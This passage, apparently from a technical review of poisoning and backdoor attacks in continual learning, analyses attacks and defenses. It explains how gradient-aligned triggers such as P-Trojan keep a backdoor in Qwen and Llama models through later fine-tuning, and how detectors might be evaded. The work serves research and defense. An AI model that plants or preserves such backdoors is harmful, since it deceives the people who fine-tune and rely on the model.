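Protection against forgetting is not enough on its own to preserve a backdoor, since the older attacks faded even though the victims used the same protective methods. BadGCL's persistence also became weak when Li and colleagues removed the part of the objective that aligns the gradients. Protection seems to preserve a backdoor when the backdoor resembles what the method is designed to protect. A more direct test would be to continue training one backdoored model with the protection on and then off.

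A backdoor can also grow stronger between the two measurements. In a sequence of 20 tasks, the BadGCL team replaced the fifth, tenth or fifteenth task with a repeat of the first. Attack success rose after each repeat, although the team describes the repeats as benign. At least two measurements are needed, and measuring after every task is better.

The clean run also needs a trigger test, because even a model with no backdoor will give some triggered inputs the attacker's label by mistake. With 70 classes, random guessing would do so 1.4% of the time, so a final success rate of 3% may mean that no backdoor is left. Subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's would show whether any backdoor remains, but the entry for the clean model's rate is blank in the BadGCL tables.

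### Language models fine-tuned in stages

Developers often download a language model and fine-tune it on one task after another. Cui and colleagues studied an attacker who plants a backdoor before releasing the model and has no influence afterward. The user first fine-tunes the model on clean data from the task under attack, then on tasks from other domains. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with three fine-tuning methods: updating all the weights, replaying old data, and freezing part of the network.

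One comparison used SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences labeled as positive or negative. The success rate of BadNet, a standard backdoor, fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning on the same task, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. Like BadGCL, P-Trojan chooses a trigger whose gradient lines up with the clean task's gradient. The similarity between the two gradients was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for BadNet, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

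Comparing two triggers gives only weak evidence that the alignment caused the difference, because the triggers may differ in other ways. But the comparison shows that a test at release can miss the difference entirely. After several rounds of fine-tuning, older attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, while P-Trojan kept more than 99%. Cui and colleagues also report that methods for limiting forgetting made backdoors more persistent, as long as the model still performed well on the attacked task. Their experiments included plain fine-tuning as well as replay and freezing, so they provide more direct evidence than BadGCL's that protection against forgetting can help a backdoor survive.

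The study's aim was a backdoor that works, leaves answers to clean prompts normal, and persists through later fine-tuning. Its research questions don't cover whether a backdoored model learns later tasks less well than a clean one. The poisoned stage comes before all the user's fine-tuning, so the poison can't erase an earlier fine-tuned task, although it could still damage abilities from pretraining.

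Measuring stability and plasticity would require a different design. An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same five tasks, poisoning only the third task for one copy. Testing both copies on the first two tasks after the third stage and again after the fifth would show how much earlier learning the poison erased and whether the loss lasted. Learning curves for the fourth and fifth tasks would show whether the poisoned copy learned more slowly. Both copies could also be tested after each stage on a held-out language, such as the Vietnamese that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used.

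### Which moments the published studies cover

According to Pawlak and colleagues, most work on poisoning in continual learning reports accuracy just after the poisoned task. In several of these studies, however, that is also the end of the sequence. The main experiments compare as follows:

| Study | Poisoned task | Results for earlier tasks | Results for later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues, main runs | Third of five, or fourth of six | Poisoning time and end | End only |
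| Abbasi and colleagues, main runs | Last | One time, since both coincide | No later tasks |
| Abbasi and colleagues, position test | 10th, 15th or 20th of 20 | Poisoning time only | None |
| Kluss and Bunzel, CIFAR-10 | Varies, ten tasks in total | Just after the victim task | Victim task when first learned |
| Hu and Duan, rare attacks | Ten of 100 | Overall accuracy after each task, not split by group | Same overall accuracy |
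| Li and colleagues | First | No earlier tasks | Average accuracy after each task, and accuracy matrices |
| Cui and colleagues | Before release | No earlier fine-tuned tasks | Attack success before and after later fine-tuning |

The attacks by Han and colleagues and by Li and Ditzler also left no clean tasks afterward.

Kluss and Bunzel's results for later tasks can't fill the gap in Pawlak and colleagues' results, because the attacks, methods and task sizes all differ.

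Hu and Duan plot overall accuracy throughout the task sequence, but their curves combine all the tasks, so a loss on old tasks could offset a gain on new ones. In their CIFAR-100 test, overall accuracy stayed so steady under attack that they called it deceptive.

Few of the studies show how much results vary over seeds or task orders, but Li and colleagues tested other orders on a graph of Reddit posts in the class-incremental setting. They found that the choice of poisoned task affected attack success more than the order of the tasks after it. When they kept the same poisoned task first and shuffled the clean tasks ten times, attack success ended at 95.6%, with a spread of 0.2 points. When they shuffled all the tasks, so that a different task came first and was poisoned, it ended at 93.0%, with a spread of 0.5 points.

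### A fuller table of results

A good results table would compare paired runs, report the three groups of tasks separately, and cover both poisoning time and the end of the sequence. The table below is an example using the BASE results on Tiny ImageNet. The overall figures at poisoning time and those that exclude the poisoned task are calculated from the published group averages.

| Tasks | When tested | Clean run | Poisoned run | Loss in points | Loss as share of clean accuracy | Spread over seeds | Spread over task orders |
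|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Poisoning time | 39.8% | 21.2% | 18.6 | 47% | missing | missing |
| Earlier | End | 23.0% | 12.5% | 10.5 | 46% | missing | missing |
| Poisoned | Poisoning time | 75.8% | 43.5% | 32.3 | 43% | missing | missing |
| Poisoned | End | 47.3% | 23.3% | 24.0 | 51% | missing | missing |
| Later | When first learned | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing | missing |
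| Later | End | 65.9% | 58.6% | 7.3 | 11% | missing | missing |
| All so far | Poisoning time | 48.8% | 26.8% | 22.0 | 45% | missing | missing |
| All | End | 41.3% | 29.7% | 11.6 | 28% | missing | missing |
| All except the poisoned task | End | 40.2% | 30.9% | 9.2 | 23% | missing | missing |

The overall accuracy loss from poisoning fell from 22.0 points at poisoning time to 11.6 at the end of the sequence, mainly because the clean model forgot more than the poisoned one and the final average includes two later tasks that suffered less. Readers who see only the overall rows could easily mistake this drop for recovery.

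The empty row for later tasks matters most for measuring plasticity, and filling it would take only one extra test after each later task.

The spread should come from the differences between paired runs. Suppose the clean accuracies for three seeds are 40%, 44% and 48%, and the poisoned accuracies are 37%, 41% and 45%. The two sets overlap a good deal, but the poisoned run is 3 points lower every time. Subtracting within each pair before calculating the spread shows the consistent loss, much as it cancels the noise in the one-weight model.

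Relative losses can be misleading when the clean run has low accuracy. If clean accuracy is 4%, a one-point loss is a relative loss of 25%, and a different seed could change that percentage a lot. Reports should therefore always give the loss in points and both accuracies alongside the percentage.

An experimenter should vary the task order in two separate ways. Shuffling the clean tasks while keeping the poisoned task in the same position shows whether the result depends on one particular sequence. Moving the same poisoned task to other positions shows how much its timing matters, though this also changes the number of clean tasks after it. Also testing the model a fixed number of clean tasks after the poisoned one, say two, would give it the same time to recover in every case.

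## Detecting a poisoned task and undoing its effects

Validation accuracy, the model's score on labeled examples held back from training, is a weak check for poisoning in continual learning because the trainer usually takes those examples from the new task's data. If a supplier blurred every image in the task, the validation images are blurred too.

Pawlak and colleagues compared validation accuracy with accuracy on clean test images, using LwF on CIFAR-100. When the task was clean, the two were almost the same. After an attack, validation accuracy still looked reasonable, but accuracy on clean images from the poisoned task was lower than in the clean run by 14.5 points for BASE, 26.7 for BAIT and 41.8 for MULTIBASE. A trainer normally has no clean test images and doesn't know what score to expect on classes the model has never seen. With BAIT, the shortcut also works on the validation images,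 because blur marks the same classes there.

The trainer can't check the earlier tasks either, since their data is gone. By the time a delayed attack like the one by Kang and colleagues causes harm, the poisoned task's data is gone as well.

A small set of trusted images of the new classes would make poisoning much easier to detect. The trainer could compare the model's score on them with its validation score, and a large gap would be suspicious however hard the task was. With 100 trusted images, the standard error of the trusted score is about 4 or 5 points, so gaps of the size that BAIT and MULTIBASE probably cause would be detectable.

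### Checkpoint, test and rollback

Without trusted images, the trainer can look for signs of poison in the model itself. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the weights before each task, training on the task, and running a detection test. If the test flags the task, the trainer restores the saved weights and continues with the next task.

Rollback removes the damage completely if the trainer also restores everything else that training changed, such as EWC's importance values, the stored examples or the generative model used for replay. Later tasks then start from a model that never trained on the poison, but the model also never learns the rejected task.

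The published accuracies allow a rough estimate of this cost. Suppose that after a rollback the model scores zero on the skipped task and matches the clean run on all the others. Final accuracy under LwF, averaged over all tasks, would then be:

| Dataset | Clean run | Task rolled back (estimate) | BASE, task kept | BAIT, task kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 50.5% | 57.8% | 46.0% |
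| CIFAR-100 | 48.8% | 38.5% | 39.1% | 39.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 41.3% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 35.1% |

By this measure, rollback beats keeping the poisoned task in only two of the six comparisons. The estimate for rollback is probably a little low, because a model that skips a task has fewer classes to confuse and goes through one less round of forgetting. Still, a poisoned task can teach the model something useful about its classes, which rollback discards.

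Rollback looks much better for the other tasks. Average accuracy on the five clean CIFAR-100 tasks would be 46.2%, compared with 37.8% after BASE and 39.0% after BAIT. A trainer therefore has good reason to roll back if clean replacement data is available for the rejected task. Otherwise, the trainer has to decide whether protecting the other tasks is worth losing this one.

The rollback column also shows that rejecting a clean task after a false alarm would lower average accuracy by about 8 to 10 points without preventing any damage.

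A poisoned task is harder to undo when it is detected late. If the trainer discovers it two tasks later, restoring the weights from before the poisoning also erases what the model learned from two clean tasks, and the data needed to retrain on them may be gone. Keeping more checkpoints doesn't solve this, because every checkpoint saved after the poisoned task contains its effects.

### Detecting poison from layer activations

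Pawlak and colleagues' detection test checks how much training on a new task changes each layer's activations (the outputs of its units). The trainer runs the task's images through the network before and after training on them, and each time averages each layer's activations over all the images. The distance between the two averages measures how much the layer changed.

The method then adds up these distances layer by layer, plots the running total, and measures the angle of the line from the first point to the last. If $d_l$ is the change in layer $l$ and there are $L$ layers, spaced one unit apart on the plot, the angle is

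$$\beta=\arctan\left(\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}d_l\right)$$

The first layer is left out of the average because the line starts at its value. Suppose four layers change by 1, 1, 2 and 4 during a clean task. The last three average 2.33, which gives an angle of 67 degrees. If a poisoned task changes the layers by 1, 2, 4 and 8, the average is 4.67 and the angle is 78 degrees. Comparing angles is therefore the same as comparing the average change per layer.

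To set the threshold, the trainer picks an early task known to be clean, trains on it several times with different random seeds, and records the angle each time. The simplest threshold is the largest of these angles, and the trainer flags any later task with a larger angle.

The detector needs no examples of poisoned tasks, but it assumes that clean tasks all change the network by similar amounts. Pawlak and colleagues used the second CIFAR-100 task to set the threshold, because the first had 50 classes and the later ones had only ten each. A clean task with unusual images could set off a false alarm. An attack could escape detection by changing the network only a little, but in a direction that harms old tasks. Pawlak and colleagues tested the detector on BASE and BAIT, not on optimized attacks such as BrainWash.

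### How often an alarm is right

The detector caught 80% of BASE attacks and 60% of BAIT attacks, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean tasks, when the threshold was set to the largest clean angle. BAIT is probably harder to detect because half of its classes are clean. This weakness is serious because BAIT did the most harm to later tasks under LwF on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The 2025 preprint describes the test set as 92% clean tasks and 8% poisoned ones, but its results don't fit those shares. With 8% poisoned, the BASE results would give an overall accuracy of 96.4%, but the paper reports 92.3%. The published percentages do fit a test set of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, or 31% poisoned. For example, 44 of 45 is 97.8%, the paper's figure for clean tasks.

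The mix of clean and poisoned tasks affects precision, the share of alarms that are correct. With 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, the detector would raise 17 alarms for BASE, 16 of them correct, for a precision of 94%. With 920 clean and 80 poisoned tasks, it would catch 64 poisoned tasks and wrongly flag about 20 clean ones, so only 76% of its alarms would be correct. If 1% of tasks were poisoned, precision would fall to about 27%.

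The other thresholds trade missed attacks against false alarms. The last two columns are calculated for a stream with 8% poisoned tasks:

| Threshold | Clean tasks flagged | BASE caught | BAIT caught | Precision, BASE | Precision, BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest clean angle | 2.2% | 80% | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| 90th percentile | 2.2% | 85% | 70% | 77% | 73% |
| Largest angle minus the interquartile range | 8.9% | 95% | 70% | 48% | 41% |
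| 75th percentile | 20.0% | 95% | 80% | 29% | 26% |

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the clean angles. Pawlak and colleagues recommend the 90th percentile, but they chose it by comparing results on the test tasks, which a trainer with only clean examples couldn't do.

The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain because it seems to rest on one wrongly flagged task out of 45. The true rate could be nearly 12%, which would reduce precision for BASE to only about 37%. The clean test tasks also seem to include runs of the same task used to set the threshold, which would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

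The published tests measured only detection. They did not measure accuracy on earlier or later tasks after a rollback, so the claim that rollback helps both is still an inference from how it works.

### When poison keeps arriving

Rollback is of little use if a large share of the tasks are poisoned, because the trainer would have to reject much of the data. Hu and Duan prove that penalties are also limited in this situation. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of tasks by either shifting the data in a consistent direction or adding noise without a fixed limit, no penalty method of the kind they study can guarantee that its error shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

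The proof for shifted data uses the one-weight model, but lets the trainer choose a different penalty for each task, so the share of the old weight that survives task $t$ is now $c_t$. If the attacker shifts every task by $\Delta$, the expected error $m_t$ follows

$$m_t=c_t\,m_{t-1}+(1-c_t)\,\Delta$$

Subtracting $\Delta$ from both sides gives $m_t-\Delta=c_t(m_{t-1}-\Delta)$, and repeating this for all $T$ tasks gives

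$$m_T=\Delta+(c_1c_2\cdots c_T)(m_0-\Delta)$$

If the product of the $c_t$ shrinks to zero, the error settles at $\Delta$. If it doesn't, part of the starting error remains even without an attacker.

Suppose the correct value is 5, the weight starts at 0, and the attacker adds 1 to every task. A learner that forgets its starting point ends at 6. If the product is 1/6, the pull toward the starting point cancels the attacker's shift, and the weight ends at exactly 5. This is a coincidence, and on clean data the same penalties would leave the weight at about 4.2.

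For noise that averages to zero, the final weight is an average of the data from all the tasks. Weighting the tasks equally reduces the noise most, dividing its variance by $T$. If the variance of the attacker's noise grows in proportion to $T$, the error doesn't shrink as tasks are added. A variance of 100 over 100 tasks leaves an error variance of 1, and so does a variance of 10,000 over 10,000 tasks.

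In both proofs the attacker poisons every task, which is the extreme case of poisoning a fixed share of tasks. If the attacker shifted only every tenth task, a learner that keeps a running average would end up off by only a tenth of $\Delta$. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that every frequent attack does severe damage. In their abstract, Hu and Duan make the stronger claim that no defense succeeds in these cases.

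The result applies to rollback, because rejecting a task is the same as using an infinitely strong penalty. If every task contains the same shift, a trainer can't detect it by comparing tasks. The result doesn't apply if the trainer has trusted data from another source.

### Task-to-task verification

Detection is more likely to work when the attacker poisons only a few tasks. Flagging every task that changes the weights a lot could also flag clean tasks that repair earlier damage. Hu and Duan's task-to-task verification uses the last two weight changes to remove the effect of everything that came before them.

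The one-weight model shows how this works. Let $z_t$ be the value in task $t$'s data, including any poison, and let $u_t=w_t-w_{t-1}$ be the change in the weight. With the same $c$ for every task, their score is the size of

$$\frac{u_t-c\,u_{t-1}}{1-c}=z_t-z_{t-1}$$

The older weight $w_{t-2}$ affects both changes. Subtracting $c$ times the earlier change from the later one cancels this effect exactly and leaves the difference between the data in the two latest tasks.

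Suppose the correct value is 0, $c$ is 0.5 and the attacker changes the fifth task's value to 10:

| Task | Value in the data | Weight after training | Change in weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (poisoned) | 10 | 5 | +5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 10 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0 |

Training on task 7 still changes the weight because the damage from task 5, the poisoned task, is not fully repaired. But task 7's score is zero because its data agrees with task 6's. Task 6 is also clean, yet it scores as high as task 5. A high score means that two neighboring tasks disagree, but it can't be used to tell which one is poisoned, so the published algorithm discards both and restores the weights from before them. If it flags the poison as soon as task 5 arrives, it also discards task 4, which was clean.

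In a network, matrices based on the curvature of the two tasks' losses replace $c$, and the score covers only directions about which both tasks provide information. The cancellation is exact for linear regression and approximate for other networks. To use full matrices for a final layer with 76,800 weights, the trainer would have to store about 18 billion numbers. A diagonal approximation needs only a few numbers per weight, but it ignores how weights act together.

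### How the error depends on the number of attacks

Hu and Duan prove that if an attacker poisons $K$ of $T$ tasks, the final squared error with task-to-task verification is at most on the order of $K^2/T$. The detection threshold has to grow with $\sqrt T$ to keep false alarms rare over a long sequence, so an attacker can shift one task by an amount on the order of $\sqrt T$ without detection. The penalty in the proof works like a running average, which divides each shift by $T$. In the worst case, all $K$ shifts point in the same direction and add up to $K\sqrt T/T$, whose square is $K^2/T$.

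For a fixed number of attacks, the error shrinks to zero as clean tasks accumulate. If the number of attacks doubles, the trainer needs four times as many tasks to keep the same bound. If the number of attacks $K$ is a fixed share of the number of tasks $T$, the bound grows as tasks are added, so it gives no useful guarantee when poisoning is frequent.

The proof assumes linear regression, tasks that all share one correct answer, and an attacker who alters only the labels. It also requires enough tasks to provide information about every weight. Even without verification, a single shift of limited size would fade under a running average. Verification also limits shifts that grow with the length of the sequence.

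Hu and Duan tested the method on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, each split at random into 100 tasks of 500 images, with ten poisoned tasks. They flagged a task if its score was more than 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. This caught every attack on both datasets, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed close to that of an attack-free run. They give no false-alarm rate. For these tests, they describe going back only to the checkpoint before the current task, instead of discarding two tasks.

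The test also differs from the theory in other ways. On CIFAR-100, the attacker shifted the image features rather than the labels, and the shift was so large that a trainer could probably have noticed it just by averaging the features in each batch.

Random splits also make detection easier. Every task contains a similar mix of classes, so neighboring clean tasks should agree. In class-incremental learning, one task might contain trucks and the next one wolves, and the score could be high even without an attacker. The accuracy figures cover all the tasks together, so they don't show how well the method protected earlier or later ones.

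### A penalty for frequent but limited noise

When every task may be poisoned, the trainer can't rely on rejecting data. Hu and Duan keep all the data and use a direction-by-direction penalty. They model the choice of penalties as a game in which the trainer expects the attacker to respond by adding a limited amount of zero-mean noise where it does the most harm.

In linear regression, suppose the model removes a share $s$ of its remaining error in some direction with each task. If the attacker puts noise with variance $M$ into that direction, the error variance rises by

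$$\frac{M s^2}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ measures how much information the task's data provides about that direction. Take two directions with $\gamma=1$ and $\gamma=0.04$, and a model with $s=0.2$ in both. The attacker can add $0.04M$ in the first direction and $M$ in the second, and so would choose the second. If the trainer lowers $s$ to 0.1 there, the attacker can add only $0.25M$. The price is that the model learns the correct answer more slowly in that direction, removing only 10% of its error with each task instead of 20%.

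The full defense extends this to many directions. It slows learning in the most exposed directions until those are all equally exposed, and keeps the usual penalty on the rest. The trainer has to estimate both the attacker's budget and the ordinary noise in the data. Overestimating the budget would slow learning for no benefit.

Hu and Duan simulated 500 attacks on a model with eight weights and ten tasks. On average, the error fell faster with this defense than with EWC, which agrees with their CIFAR-100 result. Both tests measured overall performance, not earlier and later tasks separately. The defense also does not undo poison that the model has already learned, and a consistent shift in every task would still defeat it.

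### Recovering useful examples after a backdoor attack

Rejecting a whole task is wasteful if only a few of its examples are poisoned. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who plants a backdoor in 5% of the examples in every task. Its method separates out suspicious images, corrects the labels of some, and trains again on the corrected images.

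The model uses a frozen pretrained vision transformer and adds a small network, called an expert, for each task. To find poisoned images, the method splits each class into two clusters using the transformer's features. It treats the tighter cluster as suspicious because images with the same trigger should resemble one another. If the clusters are similar in size and the class isn't unusually large, the method keeps all the images, since the split may reflect two natural kinds of image.

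The new expert first trains on the images the method kept. The most confident expert then gives each suspicious image a new label, and the method accepts that label only if the image resembles a typical example of the class. The new expert then trains on the accepted images and the clean ones. At test time, each image goes to the expert whose stored class averages are closest to its features.

Lin and colleagues describe the label check as a comparison of gradients, but mathematically it is a comparison of features. For a label $y$, the gradient for that class's row of output weights is

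$$\nabla_{W_y}\mathcal L=(p_y-1)\,h$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the expert gives to $y$, and $h$ is the vector of features entering the output layer. Since $p_y-1$ is just a negative number, the angle between two such gradients is the same as the angle between the two feature vectors. The check may still work better than the initial clustering, because $h$ also includes features from the expert.

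In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with three backdoor attacks, final accuracy was between 90.9% and 99.2%, and the backdoors worked at most 1.2% of the time. These results come from one random seed. The comparison with eleven other methods also favors the new method because it trained for six passes through the data, while the setup describes only one pass for the others.

It is less clear that recovering suspicious images matters. One test on CIFAR-100 added the parts of the method one at a time:

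| Version | Final accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Removing suspicious images only | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| With initial training on the remaining images | 61.8% | 1.2% |
| With label correction and recovery | 90.7% | 1.5% |
| With the new way of choosing an expert | 90.2% | 0.07% |

Recovery seems to add 29 points of accuracy here. But in another test, averaged over three seeds, removing label correction from the full method barely changed accuracy (91.4% compared with 91.2%). The low scores in the table may therefore come mostly from sending images to the wrong expert rather than from discarding useful data.

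In the same three-seed test, accuracy was 89.9% without purification or recovery, but the backdoor worked 27.5% of the time. The attack did little harm to ordinary accuracy, so the main benefit of the defense was removing the backdoor. Lin and colleagues report almost no forgetting on average, which is evidence about earlier tasks, but freezing each expert after its task would prevent most forgetting anyway. They couldn't compare clean tasks before and after a single poisoned one because the attacker poisoned every task.

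The method also depends on having enough clean images in each class. BASE blurs every image in a task, so both clusters in each class would contain only blurred images. BAIT blurs every image in half of the classes, and its labels are already correct, so label correction would have nothing to fix.
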